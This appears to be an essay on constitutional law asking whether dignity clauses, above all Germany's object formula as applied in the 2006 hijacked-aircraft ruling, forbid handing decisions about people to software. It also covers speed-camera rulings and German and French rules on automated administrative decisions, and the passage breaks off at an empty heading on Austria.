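# Whether constitutional dignity clauses forbid delegating decisions about people to AI

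## What dignity clauses say and what it means to delegate a decision

A dignity clause is a constitutional provision that protects human dignity as a right people can enforce in court, as a founding value of the state, or as both. Five states had such a clause before 1945. Baudoin's *The Polysemy of the Concept of Human Dignity* (2024) reports that by the 2000s the word "dignity" appeared in the constitutions of 162 states, 84% of UN members. The German constitution of 1949, the Basic Law, was the first with an independent, express right to dignity, according to Aharon Barak, a former president of Israel's Supreme Court, in *Recognition of the constitutional right to human dignity and its content* (2015). German judges later applied that right using a test called the object formula, under which the state violates dignity when it treats a person as a mere object of its action.

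Governments have handed many decisions about individuals to software. A program may calculate a pension, pick out a traveller for questioning or stop a poverty grant. Some lawyers and campaigners argue that sorting people by machine in this way treats them as objects in the sense that dignity clauses forbid. How far a court can accept this argument depends on which clause it is applying and how much of the decision the state has actually handed over.

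### The clauses side by side

The German and EU wording in the table comes from the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights' *Article 1*, and the Israeli wording comes from the unofficial translation in *Basic-Law* (1992) by the Knesset, Israel's parliament. The source for South Africa is the South African Government's *Constitution of the Republic of South Africa, 1996* (1996), and the sources for India are the Ministry of Health and Family Welfare's *The Constitution of India* (1949) and the Ministry of External Affairs' *Fundamental Rights*.

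| Text | Wording | Right or value | May the state limit it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Basic Law, Article 1(1) | "Human dignity shall be inviolable"; all state authority has a duty to respect and protect it | Both | No |
| EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, Article 1 | "Human dignity is inviolable. It must be respected and protected." | Both | No, on the official explanations |
| Israel's Basic Law on Human Dignity and Liberty, sections 2, 4 and 8 | No one should violate the "dignity of a human being as such" (2); everyone is entitled to its protection (4) | Both | Yes, under section 8 |
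| South African Constitution, sections 1, 10 and 36 | Dignity is a founding value (1); "everyone has inherent dignity" and a right to its protection (10) | Both | Yes, under section 36 |
| Constitution of India, preamble and Article 21 | Fraternity "assuring the dignity of the individual" (preamble); Article 21 protects life and personal liberty and does not mention dignity | A value in the text, a right only through the courts | Yes, by "procedure established by law" |

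The Constitutional Court of South Africa explained how dignity can be both a value and a right in *Dawood* (2000), a case about residence permits for the foreign spouses of South Africans. As a value, dignity guides how judges interpret "many, possibly all, other rights". As a right under section 10, it gives individuals a claim they can bring to court. But the court added that when someone's dignity is violated, the main breach is often of a more specific right, such as equality or bodily integrity. It relied on section 10 in *Dawood* because the South African constitution has no clause on family life.

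This habit of relying on a more specific right matters for cases about automation. If software wrongly cuts off a claimant's benefits, she can usually bring a complaint based on privacy, equality, social security or unfair procedure. A court that rules for her on one of those grounds has not held that automation violates dignity, even if its judgment mentions dignity often.

Judges who read a right to dignity into a constitution, as they have in India and France, can also decide how far it extends. According to a booklet from the Indian government's Press Information Bureau, the text of Article 21 does not show how much it guarantees, because the Supreme Court has expanded it over the years. The court now reads the right to life as a right to live with dignity. France's constitution does not mention human dignity, but Baudoin recounts that in 1994 the Constitutional Council derived a principle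 of dignity from the preamble to the previous constitution. The Council immediately added that dignity must be balanced against other principles, above all individual freedom.

The European Convention on Human Rights, which is separate from the EU Charter and has its own court in Strasbourg, contains no dignity clause in its main text. The court acknowledged this in *Bouyid v. Belgium* (2015), a case about police violence, though it noted that the word appears in the preamble to a later protocol on the death penalty. The judges still counted respect for dignity as part of "the very essence of the Convention", and they use it to interpret Article 3, the ban on torture and on inhuman or degrading treatment. They also quoted an older judgment, *Tyrer*, in which the court found a corporal punishment degrading partly because it treated the applicant as "an object in the power of the authorities".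 This wording closely resembles the German formula, but the judges used it more narrowly, to work out what "degrading" means in Article 3. A person who complains to Strasbourg about a computer program must still bring the complaint under one of the Convention's listed rights.

"Dignity" can mean quite different things in law. McCrudden (2008) argued in *Human Dignity and Judicial Interpretation of Human Rights* that, beyond a minimum core, there is little agreement within or across jurisdictions on what dignity requires. In the *Omega* case (2004), Germany's federal administrative court held that the authorities could ban a game of simulated killing as an affront to dignity, and that players could not waive the principle for entertainment. The EU's Court of Justice, in Baudoin's account, regarded this as a specifically German view. A German ruling on machine decisions would therefore not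 automatically persuade a South African or Indian court.

### Absolute rights and proportionality

An absolute right is one that no public interest can outweigh. Dignity in German law is the standard example, and Barak insists that it is absolute. In *Human dignity in German constitutional law* (2015), he calls the official translation "inviolable" a mistake, since the German word *unantastbar* means "untouchable". The German text uses a different word for freedom of the person in Article 2(2) of the Basic Law, but the English version on Legislationline, a database of legislation, calls both rights "inviolable". The next sentence of Article 2(2) allows the state to interfere with freedom of the person under a law. Article 1(1), on dignity, has no such sentence, and Article 79(3) puts the principles of Article 1(1) beyond the reach of constitutional amendment.

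If nothing can outweigh dignity, judges have to define it narrowly, or the state could not function. Bendor and Sachs (2013), in *The Constitutional Status of Human Dignity in Germany and Israel*, describe the German guarantee as absolute "and therefore quite narrow in scope". It forbids life imprisonment without any possibility of release. The Israeli right is much broader, but the state may limit it in the public interest. The South African right is closer to the Israeli one. Barak's *Human dignity in South African constitutional law* (2015) classes it as a relative right that parliament can amend.

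The EU Charter's position seems to match Germany's. According to its accompanying explanations, dignity is part of the substance of every Charter right, and the authorities must respect it "even where a right is restricted". The explanations do not have the status of law, but the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights reproduces them as a valuable tool of interpretation.

Where the state may limit a right, judges usually ask whether the limit is proportionate. Suppose a welfare office wants software to search the bank accounts of everyone who claims a benefit, to find hidden income. The court first asks whether the search is suitable, meaning that it helps to find such income. It then asks whether the search is necessary, or whether a milder measure would work as well, such as checking only the accounts of people whose papers contradict each other. Finally, it asks whether the intrusion is excessive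 for what the public gains. Section 36 of the South African constitution directs judges to consider much the same points, including the importance of the purpose, the relation between the limitation and its purpose, and "less restrictive means". Section 8 of the Israeli law requires that a limit have a basis in legislation that fits the values of the state, serve an appropriate purpose, and go no further than that purpose requires.

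The argument over automated decisions depends almost entirely on which of these two approaches applies. Under proportionality, the government's case is stronger if it can prove that its program makes fewer mistakes than its clerks, and weaker if a claimant can prove the opposite. Under an absolute right, once a court has found that the treatment violates dignity, the program's accuracy and low cost cannot justify it. Anyone who claims a right to have a person make certain decisions, *however accurate the machine*, therefore needs something like the absolute right, which courts keep narrow.

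German courts have derived a broad personality right from Article 2(1), on the free development of one's personality, taken together with Article 1(1), the dignity clause. This right covers, among other things, the confidentiality and integrity of computer systems. Bendor and Sachs point out that the state may limit it, subject to proportionality. A German judgment on data can therefore cite the dignity clause in its first line and still weigh interests in the ordinary way, which can easily mislead a foreign reader. Courts rule out weighing only when they apply Article 1(1) by itself.

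### Four degrees of delegation

Saying that software "decides" is shorthand, because officials bought the program, set it up and gave its output legal effect. Cases differ in how much anyone reviews before the output reaches the person it concerns. For example, a woman who has lost her job might claim an income support payment, which the law grants to anyone whose household income is below 1,000 euros a month.

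In the mildest arrangement, the software applies that fixed rule. It compares her income last month, 1,150 euros, with the figure in the rule and issues a refusal. Parliament made the choice that matters, and the program does what a clerk with a printed table would have done. But perhaps 300 of those euros were a friend repaying a loan, and the law allows the office to disregard such sums. Noticing this takes individual assessment, which means examining one person's own circumstances with room to depart from the general rule. If the form has no box for repaid loans, she is refused even though the arithmetic is correct.

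Suppose instead that the program gives her claim a risk score of 87 out of 100, and an official who sees the score refuses the claim. Formally this is decision support, in which software scores, ranks or flags people and a human decides. An official with the file, an hour to read it and the authority to disagree can use the score as one piece of evidence among several. But an official who must clear sixty claims in a morning, sees only the score and has to write a memo whenever she departs from it is in practice mostly approving the program's result. Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation restricts solely automated decisions, meaning those with legal or similarly serious effects that software reaches without a human weighing the case. Whether it covers the second official's refusals depends largely on whether her approval counts as weighing the case.

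In a third arrangement, the refusal goes out automatically and the claimant may ask for a person to review it. This shifts most of the burden to her, because she has to understand the letter, meet the deadline and get by without the money while she waits. The reviewer has to do more than rerun the same program, and needs the information to see what went wrong and the authority to change the decision.

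Software may instead make the final decision, with no official to reconsider it. Section 33 of the South African constitution, for instance, gives people whose rights are harmed by administrative action a right to written reasons, and requires legislation providing for review by a court or tribunal. An unreviewable refusal of a benefit would probably fail under that section before a court considered dignity under section 10. Whether review on request differs from no review also depends on what is at stake. A benefits office can pay arrears, but a later review cannot help someone whom a weapon has already killed.

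These four arrangements are hard to rank on a single scale, so it is safer to ask separately how much judgement was left to the software and at what point a person with real authority became involved. A fixed rule can run without human involvement and so produce a solely automated decision, even though it requires no judgement from the software. A risk score may settle the matter even when a human is involved, through a judgement that nobody in the office could have made or checked.

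A human decision-maker does not guarantee dignified treatment either. In *Dawood*, human officials decided whether foreign spouses could stay in the country, and the Constitutional Court of South Africa observed that the statute gave those officials no guidance on when to refuse a permit. A couple in that position might well have preferred a published rule applied consistently by a machine.

### Fixed rules and trained models

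Two kinds of software can produce the refusal, and each is hard to explain for different reasons. A rule-based system follows instructions that people wrote, such as "refuse if household income is 1,000 euros or more." The office can tell the claimant which rule it applied and which figures it used, and she can challenge either one, for example by showing that the income figure is wrong or that the programmer misread the statute. When such a system is opaque, the cause is typically something the agency could fix. Either the agency keeps the code secret, or thousands of rules have piled up over the years and no one employee understands them all.

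A trained model, by contrast, is built from past cases. Its makers give it, say, 200,000 old claims marked to show which turned out to be false, and an automatic procedure adjusts the model's numerical weights until its scores match those outcomes reasonably well. Nobody writes the rule, and in a large model there may be no rule that anyone could write down, only a great many weights acting together. The office can publish all the weights, but they won't help the claimant understand why she was refused. It can also run tests to estimate which inputs raised her score, but these only approximately describe the model's behaviour, which is less than a reason for the refusal.

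Even a perfect explanation of her score would not justify denying her the payment. Suppose the office establishes that the score was high because she had moved house twice in a year and, in the old data, people who moved often had more false claims. The law contains no condition about moving house, and she cannot rebut the explanation, because she did move twice and the correlation may be real. The difficulty is smaller where the model is simple, since a scorecard that adds up points for ten known factors is nearly as readable as a rule. It is smaller still where the score only prompts someone to check her papers.

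Di Carpegna Brivio (2026), in *Human Dignity and Quantified Self*, bases an argument about dignity on this feature of trained systems. Algorithms group people by statistical similarity, she writes, and the idea of a unique person gives way to the idea that each of us can be and do whatever is proper to our category. She also considers the opacity of digital systems hard to square with the transparency and explicability that law requires. This is a scholar's argument, not a court's holding, and the part about categories is too broad. Every income threshold also puts people in categories, and no one thinks that a threshold of 1,000 euros turns claimants into objects. The argument would be stronger if it rested on who made the category and what it is for. Parliament chose the threshold, published it and tied it to need. The group of "people who resemble past fraudsters" was produced by a training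 run, and the claimant may never learn that she was in it.

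## The German ruling on shooting down hijacked aircraft

German judges have used the object formula since the 1950s, often in decisions that found the state had done nothing wrong. It counted most heavily against the state in the Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of 15 February 2006* (2006), on a statute that allowed the air force to shoot down a hijacked passenger plane. The case did not involve software, but the judges had to explain what a state does when it treats someone as an object. Anyone who wants to apply the formula to machine decisions, or to weapons that select their own targets, has to start from that explanation.

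### What the statute allowed

Parliament was reacting to two events. On 11 September 2001, hijackers flew airliners into the World Trade Center and the Pentagon. In January 2003, an armed man seized a light aircraft, circled over Frankfurt's banking district and threatened to crash into the European Central Bank unless he could make a telephone call to the United States. Two fighter jets followed him while the police cleared the city centre. He turned out to be confused and acting alone, and after he got the call he landed and did not resist arrest.

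Under the Aviation Security Act of January 2005, the armed forces first had to observe a suspicious plane and try to warn and redirect it. If that failed, they could push it off course, force it to land, threaten force or fire warning shots. Section 14(3) permitted direct armed force only if the circumstances compelled the assumption that someone meant to use the plane to kill people, and if nothing else could avert the danger. Only the defence minister, or the cabinet member standing in for the minister, could give the order.

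Six people who often flew for work and private reasons challenged the Act. They argued that it let the state deliberately kill the victims of a crime. The court let them sue without waiting for a hijacking.

The Federal Constitutional Court declared section 14(3) void on two separate grounds, human dignity and the limits on using soldiers inside Germany. As the court then read the Basic Law, the federation could send the armed forces to help the police in a disaster, but not with military weapons. If the emergency crossed state borders, the whole cabinet had to decide, not a single minister. The second ground was enough to void the entire provision, including the parts that raised no problem of dignity.

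### Why the state could not kill the passengers

In considering the people in the plane, the court began with their right to life under Article 2(2). Parliament may limit that right by statute, but the statute must still respect the dignity clause, Article 1(1), which no public interest can outweigh. The judges held that this statute violated the clause. They based their ruling on the right to life read together with Article 1(1), and repeated that combination in the headnotes.

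The passengers and crew of a hijacked plane cannot escape, and they have no influence over the hijackers or the minister on the ground. The hijackers already treat them as objects. The court reasoned that when the minister orders the air force to fire, the state also treats them as objects to save other people, and denies their value as human beings "by unilaterally deciding whether they will live".

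The court also wrote that the state would be killing the passengers "as a means to save others", which is the least convincing phrase in the judgment. If someone pushes a man in front of a runaway tram so that his body stops it, the rescue depends on him. But shooting down the plane would save the people on the ground just as well if it were empty. If the object formula only prohibited using people as tools, the passengers might fall outside it. The reasoning depends instead on the other idea, that the state disposes of the passengers' lives completely while nothing about them, neither their innocence nor anything they might do, can affect the outcome.

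The Federal Constitutional Court discussed uncertainty at length. The pilots' association Vereinigung Cockpit told it that a fighter can approach a suspicious plane only to a limited extent, so any assessment of the hijackers' aims would generally remain speculative to the end. A cabin crew organisation added that information from the cabin reaches the ground through the cockpit, over error-prone channels, and that the situation can change within seconds. The court accepted this and called it inconceivable that a statute could authorise the deliberate killing of innocent people in a hopeless situation, "especially when such uncertainties exist".

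The word "especially" matters because, if the ruling depended on poor information, parliament could pass the same law again once better sensors were available. The court's answer to another argument suggests that it could not. The government's defenders had said that the passengers were doomed anyway, because the hijackers would kill them within minutes. The judges first replied on principle that a life has the same constitutional protection however little of it remains. Only then did they add that nobody could usually be sure the passengers were doomed.

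The court dealt more briefly with three other defences. It called the idea that people who board a plane consent to the state shooting it down "an entirely preposterous fiction". It also rejected the argument that the passengers become part of the weapon, because this explicitly treats them as things. On the third defence, it left open whether citizens have a duty to sacrifice their lives when this is the only way to save the community from destruction, because the Act dealt with accidents and crimes, not attacks on the existence of the state.

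The court also left open whether a minister who gave the order anyway would be guilty of a crime, and it described the forbidden measures as deployments "outside of a state of war". The prohibition is therefore absolute within the situation the court considered, but the judgment settles less about other situations than its tone might suggest.

### Why the number of lives saved did not count

Suppose a plane with 150 people on board is heading for a stadium that holds 50,000. Under a proportionality test, the minister has a very strong case for ordering it shot down, because the order is suitable, no milder means is left, and the gain is enormous. The court did not compare the numbers, because it found that shooting down the plane would deny the passengers' standing as human beings, which left nothing to weigh. Its finding would have been the same if the stadium held twice as many people.

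The state also has a duty to protect the people in the stadium, and the Federal Constitutional Court accepted that in special cases this duty might leave the authorities with only one effective means of fulfilling it. But it held that they may use only means the constitution allows. It added that the passengers also have a claim to protection, and that by shooting down the aircraft the state would be killing them, not merely failing to protect them.

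One objection is that the people in the stadium have dignity too, and that the judges protected the people on the aircraft by disregarding the spectators. The judgment's implicit answer is that if the state does not shoot, only the hijackers are treating the spectators as objects. This works only if killing people is different in kind from failing to save people when saving them would require a forbidden act. The judges assumed this difference without arguing for it, so a reader who rejects it will find the passage on the duty to protect rather weak.

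### Why the attackers were different

Commenting on the judgment in the *German Law Journal*, Lepsius wrote that the ultimate question was whether security concerns may override the life of individuals, and that the court's answer was "definitely not". That is too broad, because the court found no violation of dignity where the plane carries only attackers, even though they would die in the same way as passengers.

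The Federal Constitutional Court reasoned that shooting at the attackers fits their status as subjects, because the state is holding them responsible for what they have freely set in motion. They made a plan, can see the fighter jets beside them, and can save themselves at any moment by turning away or landing. The court stated expressly that the attackers still have dignity, like everyone else, and that the shooting does not infringe it.

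Uncertainty also counted against the attackers. If the authorities have misjudged a pilot who means no harm, the pilot can easily show it by responding to a warning shot, which a passenger cannot do.

Once the judges had found that dignity was not an obstacle, they applied the ordinary proportionality test. Saving lives was a weighty enough purpose, they could see no equally effective alternative, and the attackers' own control over events made the interference with their rights less serious. The judges also noted that the air force should not fire where debris would certainly hurt or kill people in densely populated areas.

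### Where the formula came from

The idea behind the formula is Immanuel Kant's. One version of his basic moral principle is that we must always treat humanity, in ourselves and in others, as an end and never *merely* as a means. The word "merely" matters because using someone as a means is not always wrong. A passenger uses a taxi driver to get home but does him no wrong, because the driver has agreed to the trip and the fare serves his own purposes.

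Günter Dürig, a German constitutional lawyer, turned this into a legal test in the mid-twentieth century. According to Bratiloveanu's *Objektformel* (2014), Dürig thought that human beings differ from impersonal nature because they have minds, which enable them to be aware of themselves, determine their own conduct and shape their surroundings. Under his test, the state violates dignity when it reduces an actual human being to an object, a mere means or a replaceable quantity. His examples included registering people and brainwashing them. Bratiloveanu dates the Federal Constitutional Court's first use of the test to December 1970, but the court's *Order of the First Senate of 16 July 1969* (1969) already contains it, with references to two decisions from the 1950s.

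The 1969 case concerned the microcensus, an official German survey of 1% of the population. The authorities fined a woman in Bavaria 100 marks for refusing to answer any of its 60 questions. A local court doubted that the state could make people reveal where they had gone on holiday, how they had travelled and what sort of place they had stayed in, so it referred the issue to the constitutional court.

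In a sentence privacy lawyers still remember, the Federal Constitutional Court wrote that the state may not claim the power to subject anyone to "compulsory registration and cataloguing of their entire personality", even anonymously, because it would then be treating the person as a commodity open to analysis in every respect. But the court was warning against a power nobody had claimed, and the woman lost. The questions about holidays concerned her outward conduct rather than her intimate life, the statisticians processed the answers anonymously, and a community needs figures to plan. The court said only that a modern industrial state must respect limits to administrative "depersonalisation".

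### The wiretapping decision and its dissent

A year later, a majority of the judges narrowed the formula in a harder case. In 1968 parliament had amended Article 10 of the Basic Law, which protects the privacy of letters and telephone calls. According to the text in *Klass and Others v. Germany*, a later judgment of the European Court of Human Rights, the amendment allowed statutes to keep surveillance secret from the people affected and to replace court review with review by bodies appointed by parliament. The government of Hesse challenged the amendment. Because the amendment changed the constitution itself, the court could strike it down only if it affected the principles that Article 79(3) protects from amendment, including dignity.

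In the Federal Constitutional Court's wiretapping judgment (1970), for which Dürig supplied an expert opinion, the majority upheld the amendment. They doubted that such a general formula could settle a particular case. They pointed out that people are often mere objects of social conditions and of the law, which they have to obey whether or not it suits them. In Bratiloveanu's rendering of the passage, treatment violates dignity only if it calls the person's quality as a subject into question or arbitrarily disregards dignity in the particular case. The authorities' treatment of the person had to express contempt for the value that human beings have as persons.

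In the majority's view, secret surveillance did not meet this standard, because the state kept quiet to protect the democratic order, not out of contempt for the people under surveillance. The state also provided another form of control where it ruled out recourse to the courts. But the European judgment in *Klass and Others v. Germany* records that the German court struck down part of the accompanying statute, because it barred the state from telling people about the surveillance even when doing so could no longer endanger its purpose.

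The vote was five to three. Gregor Geller, Fabian von Schlabrendorff and Hans Rupp (1970) dissented, arguing that the amendment was void. They thought its wording was perfectly clear and accused the majority of misreading it to avoid striking it down. According to the newspaper Jungle World, they were the first judges of the court to use a new right to publish a dissent. Von Schlabrendorff was one of the few plotters to survive the July 1944 attempt to kill Hitler, which gives some weight to what the three wrote about dignity.

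The dissenters refused to reduce the guarantee to a ban on bringing back torture, the pillory and the methods of the Third Reich. The passage appears in *Zum Menschenwuerdesatz des Grundgesetzes* (2017), an essay critical of the whole doctrine. For the dissenters, the state makes a person a mere object when it disposes of him summarily, by virtue of its authority. They thought judges could apply this standard directly. On their view, the state can violate it without showing contempt. An official who listens to a citizen's calls, never tells her and keeps her out of court has disposed of her in this sense, even if the official's reasons are respectable.

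### Life imprisonment and the prospect of release

The next major case concerned a Berlin police officer who also sold drugs. The trial judges believed that he had shot a customer who was threatening to report him, and the law required a life sentence for this kind of murder. They asked the Federal Constitutional Court whether that requirement was compatible with the Basic Law. The court ruled that it was, with conditions (*Headnotes to the Judgment of the First Senate of 21 June 1977*, 1977).

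Much of the evidence concerned the effects of decades in prison. A prison director from Hamburg described prisoners whose world seemed to come to a halt, while a forensic psychiatrist who had examined more than 100 of them found that their personalities were usually unharmed. The court called the evidence inconclusive and did not find a violation on that basis. It noted that few of these prisoners died in prison. By the end of 1975, the German states had pardoned 702 people serving life sentences, mostly between the fifteenth and twenty-fifth year of their sentences.

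The judges held that dignity still required that every prisoner have a real chance of regaining liberty, because the state touches the core of dignity if a person has to give up all hope, "regardless of their personality development". The possibility of a pardon was not enough, because officials granted pardons at their discretion, no court could review a refusal, and practice varied from state to state for reasons that nobody could check. Parliament had to set the conditions and procedure for release in law, so that a prisoner's chance did not depend on an official's goodwill. The court drew this requirement from the rule of law in combination with dignity.

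The Federal Constitutional Court's *Order of the Second Senate of 8 November 2006* (2006) allowed the state to hold dangerous prisoners beyond the time their guilt required, even if they were never released, so long as courts applied proportionality strictly and kept the prospect of liberty realistic.

The 1977 judges also considered the fact that the sentence was automatic. They saw an advantage in this, because judges with discretion had imposed very different sentences in similar cases. But they accepted so severe a fixed penalty only because the criminal code allowed exceptions, such as for diminished responsibility, and because they told the criminal courts to read the definition of murder narrowly. Of these four rulings, this one comes closest to requiring individual assessment. The Federal Constitutional Court based its reasoning on the principle that punishment must fit personal guilt,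 which it derived from dignity, personal freedom and the rule of law together. A benefits office that applies a fixed income limit is not punishing anyone, so this reasoning does not apply to it without further argument.

### What it takes to deny someone's standing as a subject

The 2006 judges restated the test, drawing heavily on the 1970 majority's wording. The state may not treat people in a way that generally calls into question their quality as conscious subjects, or their legal status, by failing to respect the value that every human being has. Whether it has done so depends on the particular situation. The test is still abstract, but the results of the four cases make it more definite.

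Having to obey a law does not by itself violate a person's dignity. A woman who must pay a tax she hates is the object of a law, because it applies to her whatever she thinks of it, but she can still dispute the assessment, take the tax office to court and vote for another party. German courts likewise accept that a criminal investigation does not violate suspects' dignity merely by targeting them. Including someone in a statistical survey is even less of a concern, as long as the survey covers only a limited part of her outward life and the statisticians remove her name.

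The state violates a person's dignity when nothing about her can affect what it does to her. Nothing the passengers did, and nothing about them, could change the order to fire, whereas the attackers' own decisions determined what happened to them up to the last moment. Like the passengers, a prisoner with no prospect of release cannot affect the outcome, because he would stay in prison however much he changed. The passengers faced death and the prisoner faced life in prison, and the court has not said how far the same reasoning applies when less is at stake.

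The 1969 warning does not quite fit this pattern. A state that catalogued someone's entire personality would leave no part of her beyond its reach, rather than ignore her. That is a second way of denying that she is a subject, and lawyers can make this argument even if every entry in the catalogue is correct.

The later rulings have moved away from the 1970 majority's position on contempt without openly overruling it. A defence minister who orders the air force to fire on a hijacked airliner presumably does so with horror, and to save lives. That is not contempt in the everyday sense, yet the Federal Constitutional Court found a violation. It cited the 1970 judgment as authority but asked only whether the state had failed to respect the person's value. A claimant today should therefore not have to prove that anyone despised her or meant to degrade her. Proof of contempt would still help,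 since the court's own examples of what the clause forbids include stigmatising and ostracising people.

### Is the formula too vague to decide anything?

Many German lawyers criticize the ban on treating people as objects. *Zum Menschenwuerdesatz des Grundgesetzes* questions the dissenters' 1970 claim that the ban directly sets standards, objecting that such a principle gives judges no standard they can apply to the facts of a case. *Grosse Wuerde kleine Muenze*, a 2001 essay in the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung*, criticizes Dürig's wording as circular. His verb for "degrade", *herabwürdigen*, contains the German word for dignity, so the formula effectively says that the state violates dignity when it lowers someone's dignity. The essay adds that the formula does not restrain judges who want to read the dignity clause broadly.

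The history supports part of this. In 1970 eight judges who knew the formula well reviewed the same amendment. Five found no violation, and three found a plain one. The formula's vagueness also makes it hard to tell whether the court is refusing to weigh interests. If a judge may consider the whole conflict before deciding whether a measure touches dignity, the judge can weigh interests at that stage without calling it weighing. The 1970 majority's reliance on the need to protect the democratic order looks much like this.

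Defenders reply that the formula tells judges what the state must not do, and that judges are meant to apply it by comparing new cases with undisputed violations, usually torture, rather than by treating it as a definition. Torturers use pain to bypass their victim's will, so that he reacts as a body, instead of persuading him or threatening him into a choice. A judge can ask whether the state is doing something similar in a new case, and can check the answer against treatment that clearly doesn't violate dignity, such as sending someone a tax bill or asking about last summer's holiday.

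This fairly describes how the 2006 judgment works. The judgment's most persuasive passage compares two groups of people in the same kind of aircraft, and the formula does explain why the court treated them differently. Bratiloveanu counts vagueness among the formula's weaknesses, but also describes it as defining what the state must refrain from and leaving the rest to be decided case by case.

The method helps much less when a practice does not closely resemble any of the clear cases. Judges who compare everything with torture will find that most things are not torture, as the three dissenters feared. A form letter refusing a benefit does not closely resemble either torture or a holiday survey, whether a person or a machine produced it. The list of clear violations can grow, though. In 1977 the Federal Constitutional Court observed that harsh punishments had given way to milder ones over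 the centuries, and that any judgment about what dignity requires rests on current knowledge and "is not valid indefinitely".

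## Speed cameras, automated administrative acts and the claimed right to a human decision

Speed cameras, which German judges have dealt with for years, are a closer comparison to AI decisions than torture or a holiday survey. A laser measures a car's speed, a fines office fines the driver, and the judge who hears the objection usually knows no more than the driver about how the device calculated the speed. Drivers have complained that this leaves them at the mercy of a machine. One constitutional court agreed in almost those words, though it decided the case under the right to a fair trial.

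### Drivers who could not check the reading

German courts treat measurement by an approved speed camera as a "standardised measurement procedure", which means a judge may accept the reading of a certified device, less a tolerance, without explaining how the device works, unless there are specific signs of an error. Formally, the camera only supports the decision because a person imposes the fine, but in most cases the reading determines the outcome. The driver needs evidence of a fault before the judge will look for one, and any such evidence is in data that the authorities hold or that the device never saved.

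On 5 July 2019, the Constitutional Court of the German state of Saarland held that convicting a driver based on a speed reading whose raw data had not been saved violated his right to a fair trial and an effective defence (case Lv 7/17). The device, a TraffiStar S350, calculates a car's speed from repeated measurements of its distance. It saved the result but not these measurements, so no expert could repeat the calculation later. The court said that citizens must be able to learn, doubt and check the facts on which the state convicts them, however small the fine. It wrote that merely assuring them that everything is in order would turn them into an object at the state's disposal, without a mind of their own.

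That is the language of the object formula, but the court objected that nobody outside the state could check the result. It did not hold that measurement by machine violates dignity. The manufacturer could meet the objection by storing the data, without changing how the laser measures.

The Federal Constitutional Court considered existing data in its decision of 12 November 2020 (2 BvR 1616/18). The authorities accused a driver of going 30 km/h over the limit, based on evidence from a different device. According to *Scope of the right of access to the files* (Fromm, 2021), the driver asked for the raw data and the device's service record, operating instructions and calibration certificate, among other things. The fines office and the lower courts refused him some of this. The constitutional court set their rulings aside. It found his wish to look further understandable because the technology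 is complex and the courts demand little proof of its results. He did not first have to point to a specific malfunction, but he had to ask in good time and for material relevant to the accusation.

This decision also rests on the right to a fair trial, which the court derives from the rule of law, personal freedom and the dignity clause together. The court has long held in criminal cases that an accused must not be merely the object of the proceedings and must be able to influence their course and outcome. The driver in 2020 won on this right, but the court did not find that anyone had violated Article 1(1), and it left the standardised procedure in place.

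A separate question is whether the state must use devices that save their raw data. In June 2023 the Federal Constitutional Court refused to hear a complaint on this point because the driver had not shown why a right to see existing evidence should also oblige the state to create it. The question later came before the constitutional court of North Rhine-Westphalia, Germany's most populous state (Verfassungsgerichtshof für das Land Nordrhein-Westfalen, *VerfGH 169/20.VB-1*, 2025). A TraffiStar S350 speed camera had recorded a man driving 47 km/h over the limit, and a local court fined him 160 euros and banned him from driving for a month. It had read the Saarland judgment and thought its demands excessive.

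The driver argued that anyone accused on the basis of technical processes and algorithms must be able to check the accusation. He relied on the rights to a fair trial and an effective defence, and cited the dignity clause as one of several provisions that together support those rights. On 11 March 2025, more than four years after he complained, the Verfassungsgerichtshof für das Land Nordrhein-Westfalen rejected the complaint as inadmissible. He had not shown that his lawyer objected to the evidence at the trial, and he had not supplied the grounds of his later appeal. The judges did not discuss raw data or describe the driver as an object.

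These cases give a person some means of challenging a machine's result. A driver who has the raw data and an expert can do that just as well if no official ever looked at the photograph, so a lawyer who cites the cases for a right to a human decision is overreading them.

### Where German law lets a machine issue the decision

With speed cameras, a person still signs the decision or can reopen it. Since 2017 German law has also allowed administrative acts that nobody signs. Section 35a of the Administrative Procedure Act, quoted in *Österreich erlaubt Bescheide ohne Menschen* (Cornelißen, 2026), allows this only if another legal provision permits full automation and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of judgement.

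An authority has discretion when the law says it "may" do something, such as close a restaurant after a hygiene offence. It has a margin of judgement when courts accept its assessment within limits, as they do with the grade for an oral examination. A town that charges 120 euros a year for each dog has neither, so a clerk could not reduce the bill out of sympathy for the owner.

Statutes often use vague terms that leave the authority no margin, because judges decide for themselves what the terms mean. One example is the test of whether a trader is "unreliable". On its wording, section 35a would allow a program to apply that test if another law permitted it, even though the test calls for considerable judgement. Section 24 of the same Act offers some protection by requiring an authority that uses automatic equipment to consider what people tell it about their own case if the equipment would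 otherwise miss it. In practice, this means that a person or a program must read their letters.

Section 35a is ordinary statute law and does not mention dignity. The *Gesetz für den Bürokratierückbau im Bereich des Bundesministeriums des Innern* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2026) revised the Administrative Procedure Act in July 2026 but did not change the section. Parliament could drop the condition about discretion with a simple majority, unless the constitutional court found that the Basic Law requires that condition. The court has not ruled on this.

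### The French ruling on algorithms that revise themselves

French law had restricted automated decisions long before that. A 1978 act barred judges from basing a ruling about someone's conduct on an automatic profile of their personality, and barred authorities from using such a profile as the sole basis of a decision. In 2018 parliament relaxed the rule for administrative authorities, and a group of senators challenged the new law before the Constitutional Council. They argued that authorities would give up their power to make rules, especially if they used programs that learn.

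In decision 2018-765 DC, of 12 June 2018, the Council upheld the law. It reasoned that an authority using an algorithm applies rules and criteria fixed in advance, and so gives up none of its powers. It also relied on the act's safeguards. The decision must state that it comes from an algorithm, and the person affected may ask for the main features of the program. The authority may not base a decision solely on the program if it cannot disclose how the program works without revealing a protected secret, or if the program processes sensitive data, such as data on health or religion. The person may also appeal to the authority, which must then decide again without relying on the algorithm alone.

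The Council also required the authority to master the program and its changes well enough to explain to the person, in detail and intelligibly, how it worked in her case. An authority therefore may not base a decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's control and approval.

A model that an agency trains, tests and then freezes seems to pass that last test, because it changes only when the agency approves a new version. It may still fail the requirement of a detailed explanation, since an agency can often explain such a model only approximately, and the Council did not say how close the approximation has to be. The Council's reasoning concerned the administration's control over its own rules and the safeguards for people's rights. It did not invoke dignity, although it had recognised dignity as a constitutional principle in 1994.

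### Austria's law on decisions without an official

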